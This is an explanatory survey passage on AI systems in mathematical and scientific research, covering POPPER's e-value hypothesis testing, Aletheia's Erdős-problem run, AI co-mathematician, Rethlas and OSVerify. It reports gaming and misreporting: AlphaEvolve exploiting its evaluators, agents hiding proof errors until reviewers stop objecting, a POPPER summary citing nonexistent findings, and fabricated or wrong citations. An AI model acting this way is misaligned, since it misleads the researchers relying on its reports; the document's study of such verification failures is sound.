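AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known results on 23 of the 67 problems, matched them on 36 and fell short on the rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have needed a few months for any one of these results, while the team got comparable ones in a day or two without being experts in many of the fields. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a problem took no more than a few hours on average.

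These figures describe a team that included experienced users and worked mostly on problems with a natural score. Bérczi's runs lasted between a few hours and two days, and the evaluator for the ranking functions needed several rounds of repairs. Georgiev and colleagues do not count how many of their problems had an exploitable first evaluator, so it is unknown how much of the saved time usually goes into repairs.

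The method is most useful where an exact check also takes little computation. For example, AlphaEvolve found 112 points on a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle, a size that other researchers had sought for months. To check the result, a program compares each point's squared distances to every pair of other points. All 683,760 comparisons use whole numbers, so the check needs no rounding or tolerance.

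Rigorous checking takes more work when the object is continuous. One problem asks for the largest solid that can move through a corridor with two perpendicular turns. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of steps, so the researchers wrote a check that follows small cells of the solid through the corridor and counts only those that provably stay inside it the whole way. The check guarantees a volume of at least 1.81, while their best estimate is 1.84. The two earlier candidates have estimated volumes of 1.74 and 1.77, so the check confirms a gain of about 0.04 over the better one, compared with an estimated gain of 0.07.

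In a statement published by Google DeepMind (2026), Tao says that mathematicians can now quickly test possible inequalities for counterexamples. Several such searches in the 2025 paper, including some on well-known conjectures about polynomials, matrices and graphs, found no counterexamples.

One failed search did correct a mistake by the researchers. The problem concerns polynomials of degree n whose roots z₁, ..., zₙ add up to zero, and the critical points ξ₁, ..., ξₙ₋₁ where the derivative is zero. One part of it asks for the smallest β such that

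|ξ₁|⁴ + ... + |ξₙ₋₁|⁴ ≤ β(|z₁|² + ... + |zₙ|²)²

always holds. For n = 5, the researchers believed that the answer was 7/25, or 0.28, and expected AlphaEvolve to find polynomials that rule out every smaller value. It ruled out only values below 0.21.

The value 0.21 comes from the polynomial (z − 1)⁴(z + 4). Its roots are 1, four times, and −4, so the sum of their squares is 20. Its critical points are 1, three times, and −3, so the left side is 3 + 81 = 84, and 84/20² = 0.21. The researchers had overlooked the condition that the roots must add up to zero. Their value would have required a polynomial with only one nonzero root, which cannot meet that condition. The search could not prove that 0.21 is enough for every polynomial, so the researchers published the corrected inequality as a conjecture, which Tang later proved.

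## POPPER, a falsification loop with a controlled error rate

One correctly computed counterexample refutes a conjecture about graphs or polynomials, but a single observation rarely refutes a hypothesis about the world. For example, one hypothesis is that the gene LCP2 regulates the production of interleukin-2 (IL-2), a protein that immune cells use as a signal. A tissue with active LCP2 but no IL-2 would not refute this, because measurements are noisy and other genes also affect IL-2. Chance or a common cause could explain a tissue with high levels of both, so that would not confirm it. A loop that tests such hypotheses needs statistics to decide when the evidence is strong enough.

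*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a loop of this kind called POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that tests can refute a scientific hypothesis but never prove it. POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, the claim that the effect does not exist, which here means that LCP2 does not regulate IL-2. If the system rejects the null hypothesis, it reports the original hypothesis as validated.

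Rejecting a null hypothesis that is true is a Type-I error, which means announcing an effect that isn't there. The user chooses the highest acceptable probability of this error, α, in advance. Power is the probability that the system detects an effect that does exist. Each round of the loop has five steps:

1. Design. An agent reads the hypothesis, the column names of the available tables and the results of earlier tests. It proposes a measurable sub-hypothesis, such as that LCP2 and IL-2 are active in the same tissues, and criticizes its own proposal.
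2. Relevance check. A language model scores the proposal from 0.1 to 1 and sends weak ones back.
3. Execution. Another agent writes and runs Python code on the data and returns a p-value, which measures how surprising the data would be if the null hypothesis were true.
4. Combination. A program converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by those from earlier rounds.
5. Decision. The program rejects the null hypothesis if the product has reached 1/α. Otherwise it starts another round, up to a fixed limit.

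### Why repeated p-values mislead

A single test that rejects the null hypothesis when p is at most 0.05 has a 5% chance of a Type-I error. If an agent runs five independent tests and reports the best one, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With fourteen tests it is 51%, and an agent that can keep inventing tests will eventually find false support for almost any claim.

Ronald Fisher's combined test merges several p-values into one, but it assumes that the p-values are independent and that the number of tests was fixed in advance. An agent that recalculates the result after every round and stops at the first success gets several chances to succeed by luck. POPPER is designed to decide whether to continue after looking at the results so far, which is called optional stopping.

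### Evidence as a bet

An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The slides in *Popper handout* describe it as "wealth". A bettor starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that are fair if it is true. Each e-value is the factor by which one bet multiplies the bettor's money. If the null hypothesis is true, no choice of bets or stopping rule can produce an expected profit.

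This keeps the error rate at or below α. Suppose the bettor stops as soon as the money reaches 1/α, and let q be the probability that this ever happens under the null hypothesis. The final amount is at least 1/α with probability q and is never negative, so its average is at least q/α. Since the average cannot exceed 1, q is at most α. The argument requires each e-value to have an expected value of at most 1 given everything observed so far.

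Huang and colleagues obtain e-values from the formula e = κ·p^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. They don't state which κ they used, but the numbers in their example runs fit κ = 0.5, which gives e = 0.5/√p. Under the null hypothesis a typical valid p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average of 0.5/√p over that range is exactly 1. Three tests might then go as follows:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product |
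|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2.24 | 27.95 |

For α = 0.05 the threshold is 20, so the loop rejects the null hypothesis only after the third test, although the first p-value would have been enough in a conventional single test. A single test would need a p-value of 0.000625 or less to reach 20. Any p-value above 0.25 lowers the product, and a p-value of 1 halves it.

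### Error rates and power

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER with α = 0.1, which makes the threshold 10. They used hypotheses from DiscoveryBench, which is based on published research in six fields, including sociology, economics and biology, and from TargetVal, which concerns genes that might regulate IL-2 or interferon-gamma, another immune signal. For TargetVal, the agents had 22 tables with about 85 million records, and a laboratory screen that switched genes on and off provided approximate correct answers. Huang and colleagues created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data. They allowed up to three tests per hypothesis on DiscoveryBench and five on TargetVal, and the main model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

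| Method | Type-I error: DiscoveryBench / IL-2 / interferon-gamma | Power: DiscoveryBench / IL-2 / interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% / 8.2% / 8.5% | 63.8% / 58.0% / 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% / 34.0% / 30.0% | 61.0% / 89.7% / 71.7% |
| POPPER with Fisher's combined test | 31.1% / 26.4% / 17.3% | 74.1% / 80.0% / 65.0% |
| POPPER with evidence estimated by a language model | 15.2% / 1.6% / 18.0% | 42.8% / 18.5% / 35.7% |
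| Self-Refine, an agent that revises its own code | 11.7% / 10.0% / 6.7% | 47.6% / 18.3% / 6.7% |
| ReAct, an agent that alternates reasoning and code | 7.8% / 0% / 0% | 38.3% / 1.0% / 2.0% |

Replacing e-values with Fisher's test tripled the error rate on DiscoveryBench, and removing the relevance check roughly quadrupled it on the IL-2 hypotheses. ReAct made few errors but found almost none of the real gene effects. POPPER's error rate on DiscoveryBench was 10.3%, although Huang and colleagues write that it stays below 10% on all the datasets. Chance could easily explain the difference.

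If every p-value is valid given the earlier results, the probability that the product reaches 10 is at most 0.25% at the first test, 0.52% at the second and 0.75% at the third. The total error rate should therefore be at most about 1.5% for up to three tests and about 3.5% for up to five. The observed rates of 8% to 10% are much higher, which suggests that the conditions for the guarantee often failed and that the errors stayed near the limit because the limit is loose.

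The results also depend heavily on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had an error rate of 23% on DiscoveryBench and 78% on the IL-2 hypotheses. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B had rates of 14% to 15% on DiscoveryBench. OpenAI's o1 had the lowest error rates, 9.1% on DiscoveryBench and 3.1% on the IL-2 hypotheses, but its power on the IL-2 hypotheses was only 33.6%. All five models date from 2024, so these figures do not show how a current model would perform in the same loop.

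Huang and colleagues also gave nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians two of the IL-2 tasks each, 18 in total. The experts' Type-I error rate and power did not differ significantly from POPPER's, but POPPER finished 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. The study was too small to show equal accuracy. Only nine tasks measured Type-I error, and a method with a true error rate of 10% has a 39% chance of making no errors on nine tasks.

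### Which assumptions rest on a model's judgment

The mathematics guarantees an error rate of at most α if three conditions hold. POPPER's program enforces one of them, which is that the decision to stop uses only the evidence collected so far. The other two depend largely on what the language models do.

**The sub-hypothesis must follow from the main one.** More exactly, if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every test must also be true. The published run on LCP2 violates this in its last round, where the agent tested whether LCP2 is more active in immune tissues than elsewhere. A gene can be active there for many reasons, so LCP2 could pass this test even if it had no effect on IL-2. The design agent accepted the test, and the relevance checker scored it 0.8. In a run on another gene, RAB39A, the design agent proposed the same kind of test and rejected it for this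 reason.

The relevance checker is a weak safeguard against such errors because its instructions cover evidence strength, mechanism and predictive value, but not whether one null hypothesis implies the other. A test can therefore be highly relevant and still break the rule. Three of the researchers rated 90 proposals by the same criteria and judged 77% strongly relevant, compared with about 85% for the model.

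The error rates in the table may also understate this problem. Shuffling the columns breaks the link between genes and tissues, so a gene in the shuffled data is no more active in immune tissue than elsewhere, except by chance. In real data, many genes unrelated to IL-2 are active in immune tissue. A test that uses this activity as evidence that a gene regulates IL-2 would produce false positives more often for those genes than for shuffled ones.

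**Each p-value must be valid given the earlier results.** In the run on the gene GRAP2, all four tests used the activity of GRAP2 and IL-2 in the same table of tissues:

| Test | p-value | Product after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.031 | 2.84 |
| Whether both are present or absent together | 0.183 | 3.32 |
| Correlation after adjusting for a third gene | 0.028 | 9.91 |
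| Correlation compared with that of random genes | 0.056 | 20.94 |

The loop needed the fourth test because 9.91 is just under 10. But if the first correlation was a coincidence, the third and fourth tests were likely to repeat it, and multiplying their results counts the same evidence more than once. If all the tests were identical, the Type-I error rate would be 5.4% with three tests, 9.95% with five and 11.6% with six. POPPER's limit of five tests therefore keeps the error rate for identical tests just under the 10% target, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

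A valid p-value also requires the agent to choose the analysis before it sees the relevant data. POPPER's design agent sees only column names and earlier results, but the execution agent sees the values and still makes some of the analysis choices. For LCP2, it first printed the gene's activity in all 54 tissues from highest to lowest, with whole blood and spleen at the top. It then chose to count whole blood, spleen and a lymphocyte cell line as immune tissues. This choice is reasonable, and the agent might have made it without seeing the ranking.

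If an agent runs two independent analyses each round and keeps the smaller p-value, the average e-value under the null hypothesis is 4/3. After five rounds, the expected product can reach (4/3)⁵, or about 4.2, which raises the guaranteed limit on the error rate from 10% to 42%. A stricter version of POPPER could use new data in each round and require the execution agent to submit its complete analysis code before the program releases the values.

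Huang and colleagues had o1 classify 128 failed runs and found no case of p-hacking, the selective choice of analyses to get a low p-value. The most common problem was misinterpreting a p-value, which occurred in 36% of failures. In 17%, a test did not follow from the hypothesis. The LCP2 run ended with the right answer, so a review of failures would not have included it.

One bad p-value was enough to produce the false positive for RAB39A. The design agent proposed testing whether genetic variants near RAB39A affect immune traits related to IL-2. The execution agent instead tested whether they affect the activity of RAB39A itself, and returned p = 2.81 × 10⁻¹³. That raised the product from about 1 to more than a million. The loop stops as soon as the product reaches the threshold, so null results in the remaining rounds could not have reversed this.

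### Verdicts that don't match the tests

A final model writes a conclusion from the results, and this step can introduce errors. The first two LCP2 tests returned p = 1. In the first, the agent had looked at a shortened list of gene names and wrongly concluded that the table did not contain LCP2. The second found no interactions with the chosen IL-2 genes. The summary nevertheless reported a strong correlation and significant physical interactions. The program correctly calculated the product as 22.68, but two of the three findings the summary cited as support did not exist.

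The instructions for this model also require it to answer "False" whenever the tests fail to reject the null hypothesis. That is a mistake in logic, since a lack of evidence for an effect doesn't refute it. An accurate answer would be "Not validated". With a power of 58% to 64%, POPPER would answer "False" for roughly four in ten true hypotheses.

Even a loop that meets all its assumptions can produce mostly false discoveries if most of the hypotheses are false. Suppose someone submits 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true. With the rates for IL-2, POPPER would validate 29 of the true ones and about 78 of the false ones, so 73% of its discoveries would be wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave two suggested remedies for future work.

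The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false discovery to 10% by dividing α by the number of hypotheses, which here raises the threshold from 10 to 10,000. A less strict procedure, e-BH, instead limits the average share of discoveries that are false. It accepts k hypotheses only if each has a product of at least 10,000/k, so with 29 discoveries, each would need a product of about 345. Under either procedure, the loop would have to continue well past its usual stopping point.

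### Successors from 2026

Later work has concentrated on the p-values themselves. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine. In each task, an agent receives a question and a dataset, chooses a statistical method, and reports a p-value and a conclusion. The correct answers come from rerunning the original analyses, and experts reviewed every task. In one example, GPT-5.4 noticed a few extreme values in a cancer dataset but used linear regression anyway. It reported a highly significant link that those values had created, whereas a rank-based test found no significant link.

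A small invented dataset shows how the choice of test affects an e-value. Take the six points (1, 3), (2, 5), (3, 1), (4, 4), (5, 2) and (30, 30). The first five show no upward trend, but the last one raises the ordinary correlation to 0.98, with a p-value of about 0.0007 and an e-value of about 19. That e-value alone would end a POPPER run at α = 0.1. Replacing the values with their ranks gives a correlation of 0.26, a p-value above 0.6 and an e-value of about 0.6. The multiplication of e-values is correct in both cases, but only the rank correlation is a suitable test for these data.

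Miao and colleagues trained an open model, Fisher-R1, on simulated datasets for which a program had computed the answer with the right method. The 14-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-5.4 and had a success rate 21% higher, in relative terms, than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Such training could make the execution agent in a loop like POPPER more reliable, but it would not help with a sub-hypothesis that doesn't follow from the main one.

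*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, in which an agent registers hypotheses, attaches evidence to them, refines or merges them, and reaches a verdict on each. In three runs, GPT-5.5 resolved every hypothesis, while GPT-5.4-mini left 36% open on average. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached the results to any of the hypotheses. These figures measure whether an agent completes the procedure, not whether its verdicts are right.

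*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies e-values to a related problem, auditing an AI system when the tester chooses each new test based on earlier results.

In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), four agents searched for models that predict investment returns and set their own standard of proof for deciding whether they had found one. The rate of false positives was high and varied between agents. Telling three of them which significance level to use, without prescribing a test, reduced false positives, but the agents also detected fewer real effects. When returns were slightly predictable, forecasts based on the commercial agents' verdicts explained an average of 0.16% to 0.17% of the variation in new data, compared with 0.23% for forecasts based on a conventional test with a correction for multiple comparisons.

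## Proofs in prose checked by a second model

Many mathematical proofs provide neither data for a statistical test nor a score for a search. An argument about groups can run for twenty pages without a formula that a program could evaluate, and translating it into Lean is slow and expensive. Such proofs have to be read, and in several loops from 2026 a language model reads them, much as referee agents judge conjectures written in prose. The model can find a real error, raise a false alarm or miss an error, and the value of the loop depends on how often each happens.

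### Aletheia's generator, verifier and reviser

Google DeepMind presented Aletheia, an agent for mathematical research, in February 2026. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe its three parts, which all work in ordinary mathematical prose:

1. Generator. It writes a candidate solution.
2. Verifier. It reads the solution and either approves it or objects.
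3. Reviser. It changes the solution in response to the objections, and the verifier reads the new version.

The cycle ends when the verifier approves a solution or Aletheia reaches a preset limit on attempts. If the limit comes first, Aletheia returns no solution.

All three parts call a Gemini base model, so it is not obvious why the verifier should detect the generator's errors. Feng and colleagues observed that a model can identify flaws it had overlooked once it is given the finished solution without the reasoning that led there. They suggest that training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing when it has to produce an answer, or that a long chain of reasoning may lend misleading support to a false result when the model rereads it. They did not establish which explanation is right.

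The verifier also allows the system to return no solution. On a set of 30 Olympiad-level problems, Aletheia returned 29 solutions, which earned 96% of the available marks. On an internal set of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions for fewer than 60%, but more than 82% of those solutions were correct. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would accept fewer answers in exchange for more reliable ones, because experts have little time to check proofs.

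Citations are a particular weakness. Without web search, the model sometimes invented papers. After training with search tools, it rarely did so, but it still cited real papers for results they don't contain. In one answer, it attributed a "classical result" about prime factors to a 1976 paper by Galambos that does not include the claim. A verifier that only checks that a reference exists would accept this citation.

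### From 700 open problems to 13 answers

In December 2025, the researchers ran Aletheia on the 700 problems then marked as open on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems. Mathematicians then graded everything the verifier had approved:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Solutions the verifier passed as potentially correct | 212 |
| Of these: too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
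| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but only under an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct under the intended reading | 13 |

Of the 200 solutions that people could grade, 68.5% were wrong and 6.5% answered the question Erdős had asked. Most of the initial graders were not experts in the relevant fields and worked quickly, so they may have discarded some correct solutions. The figures also don't show how many correct solutions the verifier rejected among the other 488 problems.

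The 50 solutions based on an unintended reading resemble misformalizations, although no formal language was involved. Suppose a problem asks for a polynomial in one variable that takes prime values at infinitely many whole numbers. The polynomial x is a correct answer unless the problem requires a degree of at least 2, and nobody has proved that any polynomial of degree 2 or higher has this property. Feng and colleagues found that the model tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer, even when an expert would immediately see that it wasn't intended. The verifier accepted these readings too.

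Sources disagree on how many of the 13 answers were new. Feng and colleagues count four, two that solve a whole problem (652 and 1051) and two that answer one part of a multi-part problem (654 and 1040). The other nine answers were already in the literature. Aletheia pointed to the existing solution in five of these cases, and in the other four it found its own argument and people later discovered an earlier one. Jiang and colleagues report five seemingly new solutions and eight from the literature.

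Both counts add up to 13, so the difference is probably one problem that the researchers first thought was new and then found in the literature. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng 2026), the primary report, went through three versions between 29 January and 5 February. The note on the third version refers to an explanation in an addendum, which would fit such a correction. Four is the safer figure because it comes from a paper revised in March. Feng and colleagues call even their own classification an upper bound on novelty.

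Such corrections are likely because some of these problems were obscure rather than hard. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper settles problem 1089, and problem 397 is nearly identical to one from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A verifier that checks only whether a proof is correct can't detect such overlap with earlier work. The experts judged that none of the four new answers would make a research paper on its own, though a generalization of one did.

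### Why a good verifier can pass mostly wrong proofs

The verifier looks much worse on the Erdős problems than on the exercises. Part of the reason must be that correct solutions to open problems are rare. Most of what passes can then be wrong even if the verifier catches most errors, as with the hypotheses that POPPER validates. The 68.5% alone therefore doesn't show that the verifier is poor.

A larger share of Aletheia's solutions were correct on First Proof, a set of ten lemmas from mathematicians' unpublished research. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia twice with newer base models, and both runs returned solutions to the same six problems and none to the other four. They report that all six were solved correctly, counting the better of the two runs for each problem.

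The two runs produced twelve solutions in total, and the experts accepted nine by majority vote. One run had a critical flaw in problem 7 and an inadequate solution to problem 8, and the other's solution to problem 5 rested on a misreading. A user with both runs would have needed an expert to know which version to keep. The experts did not always agree; for example, five of seven voted the better solution to problem 8 "correct".

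Feng and colleagues also gave the 13 Erdős problems to Gemini Deep Think without Aletheia's separate verifier. Deep Think solved eight, with about twice the computation per problem. This comparison favours Aletheia, since the 13 problems were on the list only because Aletheia had solved them. A fair test would require giving Deep Think all 700 problems and counting those it solved that Aletheia did not.

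### A rejected proof with a good idea

Rejecting a flawed proof can also lose something valuable. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, May 2026) presents a Google DeepMind workspace in which Gemini agents pursue several lines of work on one project. Each line must end in a written report, and several reviewer agents check the report's logic, citations and code. The report counts as finished only when all the reviewers approve it. If they don't, the user can still read it, with a prominent warning.

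The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on problem 21.10 of the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open questions in group theory. A presentation describes a group by generators and relations, the equations that the generators must satisfy. A presentation of a finite group is "just finite" if removing any one of its relations makes the group infinite.

With a single generator a, the relation a² = 1 gives a group of two elements. Without the relation, the powers of a never repeat and the group is infinite, so this presentation is just finite. The relations a⁴ = 1 and a⁶ = 1 together give the same group, since a⁶ = a⁴·a² and therefore a² = 1. But removing either relation leaves a finite group, with six elements or four, so this second presentation is not just finite. The problem is whether every finite group has at least one just finite presentation.

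The system started one line of work to prove the statement and another to disprove it. The agents that produced the eventual proof first searched by computer for presentations that fail to be just finite, and found two. They correctly noted that these did not refute the statement, because the same group may have another presentation that is just finite, as in the example with a. One of the reviewers of their report then spotted a method for proving the statement, and the agents switched to it.

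A reviewer then found a flaw in the resulting proof, and the system marked it as incorrect. Lackenby read the proof anyway and saw what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy". When he read the reviewer's objection, he realized he knew how to fill the gap. The system wrote out the corrected proof, which shows that the answer to problem 21.10 is yes. Lackenby then generalized the result, added examples, and fixed two minor issues found in a final review.

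The reviewer was right to reject the draft, and Lackenby knew where to look from its precise objection. A loop that kept only approved text would have discarded the proof strategy along with the draft. But success depended on a reader who could repair the proof, and Lackenby says the system works best for users who know the area.

Another user, Gergely Bérczi, brought conjectures about the coefficients in an expansion. Before attempting a proof, the agents computed small cases and found that one conjecture was false for n = 1 and n = 2, though it seemed to hold for larger n. They changed the statement, and the reviewers accepted a proof of the new version. Zheng and colleagues report that people were still checking the proof in detail.

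### Approval without correctness

Zheng and colleagues also describe a way the review can fail, which they call reviewer-pleasing bias. An agent that can't repair a flawed argument must still satisfy the reviewers, and repeated revision sometimes produces an argument that is just as wrong but whose error the reviewers no longer see. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as with AlphaEvolve's exploitation of its scoring functions, because hiding an error ends the objections just as fixing it does. Zheng and colleagues say such cases are relatively rare but give no rate, and they warn that people also find these arguments hard to untangle.

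In other cases the agents never agree. They keep revising and rejecting the proof, and the reasoning gets worse with each round, which users call a "death spiral". In the workspace, a stuck agent can pass the problem to the project's coordinator, which alerts the user. Early users learned to recognize the pattern and trust the output less.

Repeated submissions make a flawed proof more likely to pass, even if the text doesn't drift. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain fatal error one time in ten, independently in each round. If the writer keeps resubmitting the proof with only cosmetic changes, the probability that it passes within ten rounds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If two independent reviewers must both approve in the same round, the probability falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. POPPER uses e-values to correct for the same problem in repeated tests, but a prose reviewer has no e-values to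 use.

### Rethlas and its fresh referee

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Rethlas, a simpler loop from a team mainly at institutions in China. A generation agent writes a proof, and a verification agent checks it and returns its objections. Both agents run on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by default.

The verification agent goes through the proof in order and looks for skipped steps. If an assumption appears unused, it has to decide whether the assumption is unnecessary or the proof is missing an argument. It also looks up every cited theorem and checks that the terms have the same meaning in the source as in the proof, since mathematicians often use one word for several things.

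*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), written by one of the developers of Rethlas, adds details of the procedure. The loop accepts a proof only if the verifier lists no critical errors and no gaps. The generator keeps its notes between rounds, including failed approaches, but each submission goes to a new verifier with no memory of earlier rounds. The AI co-mathematician's reviewers, by contrast, persist between rounds. A new verifier can't be influenced by the earlier discussion, but it also doesn't know the last verifier's objection, so the calculation with ten rounds applies most directly to this setup.

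One of Liu's examples shows how a citation rule can cause an error. The question was about algebraic groups, and its general case was not in the literature. GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof, while Rethlas with GPT-5.5 found a correct strategy in 44 minutes. The proof needed a theorem from a copyrighted book. Rethlas requires the agent to quote every outside result in full, so the agent cited a freely available survey instead. The survey gives only part of the theorem and leaves out the statement that the proof needs. The book includes that statement, so only the reference was wrong.

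Ju and colleagues went beyond a prose check for one problem. Rethlas wrote a proof that answers a 2014 question by D. D. Anderson in commutative algebra, and the prose verifier passed it. A second system, Archon, then translated the proof into Lean and filled nontrivial gaps in it. A proof can therefore pass a prose check and still have gaps that must be filled before every step can be checked formally, even when the result is true.

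Missed errors do more harm when a system builds on its own results. Danus, a successor to Rethlas, lets several agents share a collection of statements that a verifier has accepted. In one project the collection reached 3,157 statements, and the final proof used 499 of them. If each accepted statement independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being false, the chance of at least one false statement among those 499 would be 39%. Liu reports that the verifier in Danus occasionally accepts false statements but doesn't give a rate. Danus can withdraw a false statement and everything that depends on it if someone finds the error.

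### OSVerify and the cost of false alarms

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, measured the rates of missed errors and false alarms for OSVerify, a Stanford system that checks proofs in two stages. Neither Aletheia nor Rethlas comes with these measurements for its verifier.

An error proposer first looks for anything that might be wrong. It splits the proof in two, splits the parts again, and examines each piece with the whole proof still available. An error validator then considers each proposed error separately and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial. Confirming an error should be easier than finding one, because it requires judging a single point rather than searching the whole text. In a test with the same model, the validator's scores separated good from bad much better for specific errors than for whole solutions (0.90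 against 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The validator judges each proposed error several times. Suppose it judges three errors eight times each, and calls the first substantial once, the second six times and the third never. The proof's score is the highest share, 6/8, and the system rejects the proof if this score reaches a chosen threshold. It uses the highest share rather than the average because one substantial error is enough to invalidate a proof.

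This rule makes false alarms a serious danger. If the proposer raises 20 objections to a correct proof and the validator wrongly confirms each with a probability of 1%, the proof has an 18% chance of rejection. Correct solutions are rare in research, so rejecting one is a significant loss. Nie and colleagues therefore limit the share of correct solutions that the system may reject and compare how many wrong ones each method catches within that limit.

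They tested it on solutions to problems from the Putnam competition, on Hard2Verify, a set for finding mistakes in competition proofs, and on FirstProof-Eval, which uses research-level problems. The verifiers had no access to reference solutions or Lean. With at most 5% false alarms, these are the percentages of wrong solutions that each method rejected, first with gpt-oss-120b and then with GPT-5 mini, two OpenAI models:

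| Method | Putnam | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment of the whole solution | 0 / 0 | 54.4 / 66.3 | 0 / 0 |
| Votes from repeated judgments | 38.4 / 58.1 | 69.2 / 82.9 | 35.9 / 42.6 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 / 82.9 | 84.7 / 85.7 | 58.0 / 60.0 |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6 / not reported | 83.2 / not reported | 62.3 / not reported |

A zero means the method could stay within the limit only by passing every solution. A single yes-or-no judgment has no threshold to adjust, so if it rejects more than 5% of correct solutions, it can't be brought within the limit.

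Splitting the work helped clearly on the Putnam and research problems, but only slightly on Hard2Verify with GPT-5 mini. With gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify still accepted about 25 of the 59 wrong solutions in FirstProof-Eval. Nie and colleagues chose weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability, so the table does not show how OSVerify performs with the newest models.

The 5% limit is also uncertain because FirstProof-Eval has only 35 correct solutions. The limit allows one false alarm, but a method with one false alarm in 35 could have a true rate of up to about 15%. For new problems, Nie and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold from a small sample of solved ones or using one from a similar set, but they leave open how to choose it reliably.

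### Errors that two reviewers share

Every system described so far in this section uses language models to check language models. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey automated research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and use "verification gap" for the difference between producing a claim and letting others check it. Of 24 working systems, mostly for research on AI itself, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public versions of the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. They also point out that self-criticism does not guarantee an independent check.

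The same objection applies when the critic is a separate agent from the same model family. Aletheia's generator and verifier both use Gemini, and both Rethlas agents use GPT-5.4 by default. Models with the same training may make the same errors about a theorem and fail to detect the same missing condition.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 90% of flawed proofs, so each misses 10%. If their misses are independent, both miss a flawed proof with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they always miss the same proofs, the second reviewer adds nothing and the figure stays at 10%. Between these extremes, it depends on the correlation ρ between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide:

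P(both miss) = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

| Correlation ρ | Flawed proofs that pass both reviewers, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 32 or 33 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

Even if each reviewer is known to be 90% accurate, the rate at which both miss a flaw is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten. An experimenter would have to give both reviewers the same flawed proofs and count how many both miss to reduce that uncertainty.

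Adding reviewers from the same model family has limited benefit if they all miss some of the same errors. Suppose one reviewer passes 10% of flawed proofs, and 5% of flawed proofs contain an error that no model in the family can recognize. If the reviewers otherwise miss errors independently, 5.3% of flawed proofs get past two reviewers and 5.0% get past three. Adding more reviewers from that family cannot bring the share below 5%.

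Nie and colleagues observed this kind of pattern when they asked one model for more and more judgments of the same solutions. The share of wrong solutions it caught rose and then levelled off. Aletheia's Erdős run points the same way. The generator misread the problem in 50 of its 63 technically correct solutions, and the verifier passed all 50. The wording of some problems may have contributed to the misreading, but a verifier that misreads a problem the same way as the generator can't catch the error.

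Using models from different companies reduces the risk but does not remove it. Liu reports an example from a paper on the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found an error that affected three places and suggested corrections. If each of the twelve rounds had had an independent 50% chance of finding the error, the chance of all twelve missing it would have been 1 in 4,096. Either the error was very hard for these models to detect or their misses were strongly correlated. Changing the checking procedure helped in this case after using several models had not, but Liu co-wrote both the proof and OSVerify, and selected the example.

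### Objections that a person can check

Shared errors are mainly a problem for approvals, because a person can check a specific objection without trusting the model that raised it. OSVerify found mistakes in every one of a group of eleven OpenAI preprints on prominent problems. Liu reports that experts confirmed the mistakes and that the main conclusions still held after revision.

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez (2026) reports that he similarly used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his areas of interest. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and he examined each one himself and confirmed that all five were real. In some cases, there was a counterexample to a theorem as stated.

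One of the five papers was his own, from 2023. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol reported that the proof of a theorem described certain transformations incorrectly, but that the theorem still seemed to hold. His co-author had noticed the same problem a few months earlier, but the published paper had still not been corrected. The AI apparently had no access to the co-author's finding.

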